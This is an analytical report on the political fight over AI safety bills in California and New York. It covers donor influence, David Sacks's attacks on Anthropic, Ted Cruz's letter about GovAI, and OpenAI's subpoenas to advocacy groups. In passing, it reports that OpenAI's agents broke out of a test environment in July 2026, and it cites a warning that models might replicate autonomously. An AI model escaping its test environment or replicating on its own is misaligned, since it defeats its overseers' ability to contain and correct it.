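Three of the most important business groups in the fight, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected that SB 53 left out small developers. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with an influential model, and wrote of the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The objection may have been partly tactical, since extending the bill to small firms would make it more expensive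 and add to its opponents. Still, none of the three groups argued that a network of donors had invented the danger.

While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office also published statements from eight individual supporters in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies had fewer legal requirements to meet than sandwich shops. Clark Barrett, a co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called the bill "a positive step". The chief executive of Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, also praised it, which shows that effective altruists were not the only rich donors backing the bill.

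The release adds fewer independent voices than it seems to. Four of the eight people quoted spoke for, or led, organisations that the committee had already listed: Elicit, Scorecard, Common Sense Media and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The senator's staff also chose whom to quote.

### Letters from performers and AI company employees

SB 1047 gained better-known supporters after the June analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reports that by the end of August 2024 they included Elon Musk, Anthropic and the newspaper's editorial board. Musk had once been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, so critics could place him inside the network. But he also owned an AI company that the bill would probably have covered, and nobody could plausibly say that a grant had bought his support.

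SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, wrote to Newsom in favour of SB 1047, and a group of celebrities sent a separate letter. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because the performers' most obvious concern about AI was that studios might copy their faces and voices, and Newsom had already signed two bills on digital replicas. The celebrities thanked him for those and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. Famous actors have no special knowledge of frontier models, and a well-connected campaigner can collect their signatures quickly. The union's letter carries more weight because its elected leaders had to answer for it.

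Academics and employees of AI companies also wrote in support. The employees' letter is a better test of the astroturfing charge, because most of the AI industry opposed the bill. The signers worked on the models and might have annoyed their managers by signing, so they were unlikely to be doing it for a donor's money. Some probably shared the beliefs of the effective altruism movement, which has many members in AI laboratories. That would put them in the same intellectual circle as the funded groups, but it would not mean they were paid for their support.

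### Zoe Lofgren and the Democratic opposition

SB 1047 had opponents outside the industry, including eight California Democrats in Congress, the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was one of the earliest, writing to Wiener in August 2024.

Wiener answered Lofgren's objections one by one on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Her central complaint was that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Critics of Open Philanthropy had made much the same complaint in Politico in 2023.

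Wiener replied that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" who worried about science fiction. He wrote that the bill focused on severe, tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid, rather than on existential risks. He cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both identified biological and other weapons as a possible threat from their models, and an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to soon be able to create new pathogens.

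The text of the bill mostly supports him, because it covered harms far smaller than extinction. But Lofgren had some grounds for her reading, because the bill's best-known sponsor had tied it to extinction at an early hearing. In the letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, the Center for AI Safety argued for the bill by citing its own 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" and a warning that future models might be able to replicate autonomously. In the passage that the Assembly committee quoted in June, the CAIS Action Fund wrote instead about public safety, national security and helping academics and start-ups to compete. Committee staff chose both passages, so the change in emphasis may be partly theirs.

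Wiener responded to the 'present harms' criticism by explaining that California usually considers bills one at a time, while Congress often combines them. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, political advertisements and automated decisions about people. Legislators had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. He added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. This is a good response to the claim that California was ignoring present harms, but a weaker one to the worry that SB 1047 was taking most of the attention.

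The two also disagreed about whether the bill was premature. Lofgren wrote that the standards developers would have to consult did "not yet exist". Wiener pointed to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and to commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating. Lofgren was right that the agency's guidance was still a draft, and a developer could fairly ask how a court would judge its compliance in the meantime. Wiener had a stronger case against her prediction that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were.

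He called her claim that the bill was moving quickly "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline eleven months earlier and the bill had already passed five committees and a floor vote. He also wrote that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. That suggests the bill's supporters had done little to win over one of the most knowledgeable members of their own party.

None of the objections Wiener answered concerned the sponsors' donors. Lofgren's opposition suggests that dislike of SB 1047 was not limited to the industry and its investors. She shared much of the supporters' distrust of technology companies but still thought SB 1047 was the wrong bill.

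### What the polls measured

Supporters of SB 1047 and the California Chamber of Commerce each commissioned polls about the bill, and the results varied with the wording of the questions. The two sides also described the bill differently in letters to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Encode Justice said it set "essential safeguards" for models that would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist, while the Chamber objected to requirements it considered vague and perhaps technically impossible, harsh penalties and possible criminal liability. Both letters referred to real parts of the June text, which still required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

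Someone who hears only the first description will view the bill more favourably than someone who hears only the second, and few people had followed the bill closely enough to notice what a pollster had left out. Campaigns can use such polls to learn which argument works best, but the polls are poor evidence of what Californians wanted before they heard about the bill, whichever side paid for them.

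National polls on AI in general don't depend on how a particular bill is described. In the autumn of 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 80 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters had reminded them of competition with China. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. These figures appear in thezvi, the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly favours action on AI risk. Mowshowitz himself doubted that voters would appear as hostile to AI if the results were adjusted for how little they had thought about the subject.

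Unlike the question on jobs, which was about what AI *will* do, the question on survival was about what it *could* do. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might well say it is likely that AI "could" pose a threat. So the 64 per cent figure doesn't show that a majority expects disaster.

Shor also measured how much AI mattered to voters. It ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime, and had gained as much importance in one week as in the whole previous year. That week followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, about two months after the OpenAI incident.

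If AI was still in 22nd place after all that, it was probably lower in 2024 and 2025, when California was debating SB 1047 and SB 53. This partly supports the critics' claim. Voters may have liked the idea of safety rules, but hardly any can have been pressing their legislators for a bill on frontier models. Organised groups did that, as they do for most technical legislation.

### David Sacks's comparison with China

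In November 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, arguing that the donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI itself. According to Roytburg, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", chiefly from Open Philanthropy.

Comparing China with the United States is not enough to show that donors caused the gap in opinion, because the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect what people think of a new technology. The Chinese government controls the press and promotes AI as a national goal, and many Chinese people have seen new technology arrive while their incomes rose rapidly. Respondents there may also be careful about criticising something the state supports. To show that donors were the cause, Sacks would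 need to compare the United States with similar countries where the donors spent little.

That comparison counts against his argument. International surveys have generally found much more optimism about AI in China and the emerging economies of Asia than in rich Western countries. Canadians and the French also tend to be doubtful about AI, although effective altruist donors have spent far less on shaping debate there than in the United States. If American money caused the distrust, it is hard to explain why people in countries that received so little of it feel much the same.

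The survey question is also too broad for Sacks's purpose. Someone can think that AI does more harm than good because of cheating in schools, lost jobs or fake videos, without having heard that AI could cause human extinction. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears were "not the ones the billionaires talk about", and gave cheating, bias and job losses as examples. If the donors funded a campaign about extinction and the public came away worried about cheating in schools, the campaign was not very effective.

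Adelstein's argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In Shor's polling a year later, job losses were still the more common fear, but a majority also agreed that AI could threaten humanity's survival, the danger that the donors had paid people to study and publicise. Their spending may have contributed to that view, because it helped support the researchers and organisations that journalists turned to when something went wrong.

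The timing suggests that events did more than donations to raise voters' interest. Donors had been funding work on AI risk for over a decade, but voters' interest jumped within days of the resignation and within months of the OpenAI incident. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he described a meeting with one representative in Washington that autumn where at least six members of Congress came in to ask questions.

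Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it thought AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks. A funder would be expected to say that, so the statement doesn't settle how its grants affected opinion. But Sacks claimed to have found an effect, and the gap between China and the United States does not show one.

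## What did federal officials allege in 2024 and 2025, and how were they answered?

Between November 2024 and November 2025, federal officials took up the charge of hidden influence. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into whether a British research group was breaking the law on foreign agents. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to shape regulation in its favour, and in November he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors. Rich donors did pay for much of the work on AI risk. But Anthropic's record on the state bills gives little support to the accusation that it wanted to hurt smaller competitors.

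### Ted Cruz and the British research group

Senator Cruz of Texas was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and about to become its chairman. On 21 November 2024 he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Britain. He published the letter on 2 December, and the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes it at length.

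The letter relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to register with the Justice Department. Cruz wrote that GovAI had commented on federal AI policies, spoken at the Senate's AI forums and lobbied officials in Washington. It was holding a conference in San Francisco that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz thought GovAI had helped shape federal guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cited the group several times. He called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and noted that its director lived in Britain.

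This showed that GovAI was British and tried to influence American policy, but the group had done most of these things under its own name. The law covers agents who act for somebody else, and in the published extracts Cruz did not identify a government or donor that gave GovAI orders. He came closest by mentioning its research with the AI Safety Institute. He also called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", which would make its American staff the agents. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024) took him to mean that GovAI was itself the agent. On either reading, GovAI might have broken a filing rule without deceiving anyone about its views.

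Cruz was looking for foreign influence, and the extracts do not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, an American funder of GovAI. He also suspected GovAI of promoting "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. In 2023, Politico's sources had made the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy's network gave too little attention to such problems.

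Cruz asked the department for any registration papers, its correspondence with GovAI since January 2023, and its contacts with GovAI and other foreign groups about the department's own use of AI. Coulter (2024) reported in *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy* that GovAI called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reported that the department did not immediately say whether it would respond. Cruz had set a deadline of 12 December, less than six weeks before Garland left office. News coverage from before the deadline records no answer from the department. The letter is evidence that Cruz suspected GovAI, but not that GovAI had done anything wrong.

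Cruz was suspicious of technology companies as well as nonprofits. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he announced an inquiry into companies that he said were paying the salaries of federal staff. The companies were using the same 1970 law that allowed Horizon to place its fellows in government. Others later copied his approach to foreign influence. In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden and five other House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in AI policy. Gooden's office complained of "obscure funding streams" in a press release, but the foreign power it named was China.

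### Sacks and the "doomer narratives"

Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, made the charge of astroturfing outright that spring. After Barack Obama shared an article about AI and jobs that quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Sacks wrote on X that the post was "part of an influence operation" organised by "Effective Altruist" billionaires. He warned Republicans against "an astroturfed campaign by the 'AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex'". He gave no evidence that anyone had asked Obama to share the article. Obama also posted under his own name, which makes the post an odd example of astroturfing.

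In his best-known post of the summer, on 9 August, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant the forecast that one leading model would begin to improve itself, leave the others far behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". He pointed out that the leading models had similar scores on standard tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that five American companies were competing at the frontier. The post, which New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) copied in full, did not mention donors. Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" but admitted that it could change, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quoted this caveat.

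The evidence in mid-2025 favoured Sacks on that forecast. But the state bills did not depend on it, because a model can help someone make a biological weapon without being far ahead of its competitors. If five companies have equally capable models, a would-be attacker has more models to try.

Sacks also wrote that AI models had made no progress in setting their own goals and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment in July 2026, although the incident was not the runaway improvement he had ruled out.

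### The attack on Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks turned from the forecast to Anthropic's motives. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

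Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compared the law's disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine. He thought simple rules now could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that held back nuclear power.

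In the same week, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through its influence in California. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan also described effective altruists and the AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry at losing influence. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, he later celebrated Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

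He had a point about California's reach, since SB 53 applies to large developers wherever they are based, and New York later copied much of it. But nobody sneaked the law in, because Newsom's office advertised it as a national model and the state Senate had passed the bill with no votes against. The charge of partisanship is weaker still, because nearly every Republican US senator had voted in July to let states keep regulating AI.

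People with financial stakes in AI companies then joined the dispute. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, endorsed Sacks's reply.

Amodei responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the company's work for the government, including a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also said tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. Nextgov's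 *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presented the statement as a direct reply to Sacks.

Sacks denied that he was singling out Anthropic. According to Nolan, he noted that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic itself had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

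### Anthropic's record on the state bills

Amodei's statement defended SB 53, the bill on which Anthropic had the easiest case, and did not mention SB 1047, an earlier bill that fits poorly with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Scott Wiener had been working on SB 1047 for over a year before Anthropic asked him in July 2024 for changes that would weaken it. These included dropping the planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, though a company hoping to capture a regulator would normally want one to exist. The Los Angeles Times counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters by the end of that August, but the company never formally endorsed it.

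All of this served Anthropic's interests, since a milder bill would have saved it money too. But the company was acting like a large business protecting itself from regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks described.

SB 53 fits the accusation better. Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back it, and OpenAI did not say it could "live with it" until the bill had passed. As Anthropic's letter to legislators implied, complying would cost Anthropic little, and it might cost a less careful rival more. Anthropic may also have gained some goodwill among customers who wanted a cautious supplier.

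However, the companies this might hurt were other large ones. SB 53 exempts start-ups from its heavier duties, and most do not train models large enough for any part of the law to apply. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, 14 times the law's revenue threshold. When Sacks said that regulation was already damaging start-ups, SB 53 had been signed only two weeks earlier and would not take effect until 2026. Uncertainty about future rules can deter investors before a law is in force, but Sacks gave no example.

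He also overstated how much of the "frenzy" came from Anthropic. Other groups sponsored SB 53, and Wiener based the bill on the advice of Newsom's working group. Most state bills on AI, such as those on deepfakes, did not concern frontier models, and nobody has shown that Anthropic was behind them.

Sacks could find more support in Anthropic's position on preemption. The company opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53. But one company's lobbying cannot explain the Senate's almost unanimous vote against the freeze. Amodei wrote that he had objected because the freeze offered no federal rules in place of the state ones, and that he would prefer a uniform national standard. That preference does not fit a plan to exhaust start-ups with fifty sets of rules, although a company risks little by asking Congress for a national law when,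 as Clark pointed out, Congress rarely acts quickly.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks brought up the donors again, using Weiss-Blatt's totals to allege a billion-dollar campaign against AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks named Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz among its backers, and thought that Open Philanthropy had gone beyond warning of risks and had bought publicity about "Godlike" AI. Bankman-Fried was an unlikely backer of a 2025 campaign, since he had stopped giving when FTX collapsed in 2022.

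The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that AI developers themselves saw a few per cent chance that AI could cause human extinction. He said the fact that some rich people shared this view was no argument against it. That is right as far as the danger goes, but Sacks was also asking who had paid to persuade the public, and the donors' wealth is relevant to that question. Adelstein also laughed at the idea that effective altruists were a cult, and said he would like to see a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year. A charity's good results are some reason to admire its members, but they don't show how those members came to their beliefs about AI.

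Open Philanthropy had begun to change how it presented itself before Sacks's November post. On 15 October, the day after Sacks attacked Anthropic, it renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to correct "common misconceptions" about its work. The foundation had probably planned the change before that attack. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said openly that most of the programme's money still went to preventing catastrophes. The foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, argued in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* that safety is a form of progress and that further innovation depends on it.

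Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, later conceded part of the critics' argument about its importance. When Smith asked him in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* whether organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Berger replied that they "clearly would not". Sacks was therefore right that a few donors had built much of the field, but he had not shown that the field had created public opinion. He had no better evidence by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race.

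### Sacks's own investments

On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's business interests. *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025), from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Sacks, quotes a description of his post as "one of the most advantageous moonlighting roles in the federal government", a reference to his advising the White House while still working as an investor. The blog emptywheel (2025) criticized the Times as too gentle and accused Sacks of arranging a bailout for the technology industry.

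Sacks answered with a long complaint about the Times's methods. According to Gizmodo, he suggested that the paper had shown its bias by asking him about claims and then leaving them out of the article once he had refuted them. Gizmodo replied that this is how reporting should work. Marc Andreessen compared Sacks to the businessmen who once served the government in emergencies for a dollar a day. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, called the article "almost strategic sabotage".

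Sacks had removed some conflicts of interest. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that his firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Musk's xAI when he became an adviser. Both companies build frontier models. But Sacks had presented himself as the defender of start-ups, which venture capital firms like Craft invest in. If Anthropic's revenue is a reason to doubt its support for SB 53, Craft's investments are also a reason to doubt Sacks's opposition to state regulation, though neither is much evidence of whether the law is good.

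### Sincere believers or cynical monopolists?

Sacks's accusations of October and November describe very different people. A company with a strategy of "fear-mongering" spreads alarm to make money, but the donors in his "Doomer Industrial Complex" were giving money away, apparently because they were alarmed themselves. Andreessen's 2023 essay had the same tension, since it described both a cult and profiteers. Unlike a cynic, a true believer would keep supporting rules after they became expensive for his own company.

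Andreessen answered that the sincere advocates and those who stand to profit are separate people on the same side, as in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The donors and advocacy groups would be the Baptists and Anthropic the bootlegger. This removes the contradiction but weakens the accusation. The bootlegger has to profit from the particular rule in question, and SB 53 does not keep start-ups out of Anthropic's market. Since bootleggers and Baptists need not cooperate, the theory also doesn't support the idea of an "industrial complex" with a plan.

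It doesn't help much with Clark either. Sacks made his accusation in reply to an essay in which Clark described his own fear. If Clark meant what he wrote, he was a Baptist, and Sacks gave no reason to doubt that he meant it.

Anthropic's leaders may honestly believe that AI is dangerous and also find it convenient to believe that a careful company like theirs should build it. This mix of motives is plausible, but it makes the charge hard to test, because a critic can attribute every costly decision to zeal and every profitable one to greed. Anthropic's record fits neither extreme. A zealot would probably not have asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047, and a pure cynic would probably not have angered the White House over preemption while seeking government contracts. Amodei soon tried to limit the damage. In December 2025 he met administration officials and senators from both parties, and *Anthropic’s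 Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the meetings as an attempt to mend relations.

Sacks later softened the claim about motives. He discussed Anthropic on 27 March 2026 on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. By then he was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. In a paraphrase by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative outlet, he allowed that the company might be acting from ideology and not from a wish to shut out competitors. He said it was still "a form of regulatory capture", because the rules Anthropic wanted would favour big companies and keep new ones out.

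In October, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "strategy based on fear-mongering", which requires an intention. The March accusation is a prediction about the effects of a rule, so its merit doesn't depend on the motives of Anthropic's leaders, and it is easier to check. Sacks said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to sell advanced chips abroad and to release new models. He was largely right about chips, since Amodei openly favours strict export controls, but these mainly hurt chip makers and their Chinese customers. The law that Anthropic had backed in California does not require companies to get permission to release models.

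By August 2026 Sacks had returned to something closer to the original charge. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks again accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. On All-In, the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". A company spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself.

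Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the enormous cost of computing. He also rejected Baker's complaint that his warnings had turned the public against AI. He thought the public distrusted AI companies because the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

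Sacks then compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" while China moved ahead. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so delays that a restaurant could survive might ruin a young AI company. Sacks's warning is a serious objection to a licensing agency, but not to SB 53.

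## How was the charge made against the later state bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

While David Sacks was blaming effective altruist donors for the state bills, OpenAI thought Elon Musk might be paying or directing nonprofits that had criticised it. In 2025 the company used its legal battle with Musk to demand records from these groups, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. It has produced no public evidence for its suspicion. Opponents of New York's RAISE Act concentrated on its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores. Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from technology investors and executives, called the bill "ideological" and tried to keep him out of Congress. Bores lost his primary in June 2026 to another supporter of the bill.

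### Where SB 53 came from

SB 1047 grew out of Scott Wiener's own outline, which the bill's sponsors helped him fill in. SB 53 had a more official origin, in a working group that Governor Newsom convened in September 2024 after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had attacked SB 1047 in Fortune, co-led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's college of computing.

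The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies could keep developing AI while outsiders gained more ways to check their safety claims. Senator Scott Wiener's office credited the report for SB 53's main provisions: published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But it acknowledged that the report did not endorse any particular legislation. Encode helped turn the report's general advice into clauses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

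The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53, but Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed on from SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the Action Fund, joined Encode in 2024 and worked on SB 53 as its general counsel. Anyone who objected to SB 1047 because AI safety groups had helped write it could object to SB 53 for the same reason.

The changes to the bill's text are better evidence that the sponsors did not control it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits and cutting the penalties, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Companies would give a state office confidential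 summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally, rather than publish them. Legislators also stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

Groups that wanted strict regulation had little reason to ask for these concessions. They kept supporting the weaker bill, so the concessions don't show that Wiener would have overruled sponsors who objected. But Newsom's panel supplied the main ideas and the bill's opponents won many of the changes, so it is hard to describe SB 53 as the work of one network. None of this shows who paid the sponsors, which was what interested OpenAI.

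### Why OpenAI suspected Musk

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He later sued, accusing its leaders of abandoning their shared mission to make money. In February 2025 he also bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Citing a court filing, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* that Musk had sought help with the financing from Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Both men ran competitors of OpenAI, so the company's lawyers had good reason to ask who else was working with them.

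Meanwhile, several nonprofits were fighting OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode went further than most and supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a statement to a court from someone outside the case. Calvin argued that OpenAI's founders had made it a nonprofit to protect its promise to benefit the public, and that it should keep that promise.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was one of the first groups OpenAI suspected. It supported a California bill that could have hindered the company's restructuring. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025) described a letter to CANI from OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom. She suggested that CANI was echoing Musk's court arguments. CANI's spokesperson denied that Musk funded it, called it a "grassroots" organisation and named the Harvard law professor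 Larry Lessig among its funders.

O'Leary later complained that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", and she wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question, especially for a group that calls itself grassroots. If a rival's owner were secretly paying for CANI, that would be astroturfing in the strict sense. But some of OpenAI's evidence was very poor. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that the company suspected a link to Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by "Tesla Place, LLC". The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

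OpenAI also complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying laws. NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* reported that OpenAI accused CANI of breaking those laws and hiding ties to Musk. A complaint to a regulator seems a better way to test such an accusation than a demand for private papers, because a regulator can investigate a group's funding without handing the group's correspondence to its opponent.

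### What OpenAI demanded

By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had sent them subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, named CANI, Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the consumer campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI also sent personal subpoenas to Calvin, FLI president Max Tegmark, and Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

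Calvin received his subpoena in August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. He waited until Newsom had signed the bill before telling the full story on X on 10 October, because he did not want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow it. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job, and that this one had telephoned first. Kwon himself posted the contents of the subpoena, and thezvi reproduced all nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*.

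| Request | What Encode had to hand over | Limited to Musk and his associates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg in its advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to these four |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to these four |
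| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The names of all its funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance and structure, and any changes to them | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on Musk's bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

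The seventh request mentioned Musk only as one example of what Encode had to include. Taken literally, it covered Encode's drafts, its plans for passing SB 53 and its messages to legislators. OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill, so it was asking to read the other side's correspondence during a political fight.

Field reported that OpenAI had asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had on two other bills, AB 501 and SB 1047. AB 501 was obviously connected with the dispute because it might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than four months before Musk's bid. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, but that is a weak reason to demand a small nonprofit's papers on it. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 dealt with whether OpenAI should be a nonprofit.

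The fifth request directly concerned the claim of hidden funding. Kwon was right that Encode's funding was "not fully disclosed", because Encode has named FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters but has not published a full list with amounts. American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the thezvi article and called his own legal analysis amateur, thought the request violated the protection that US law gives to private association. A group can still choose to publish more than the law requires to answer a charge of astroturfing.

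### How Kwon explained the subpoenas

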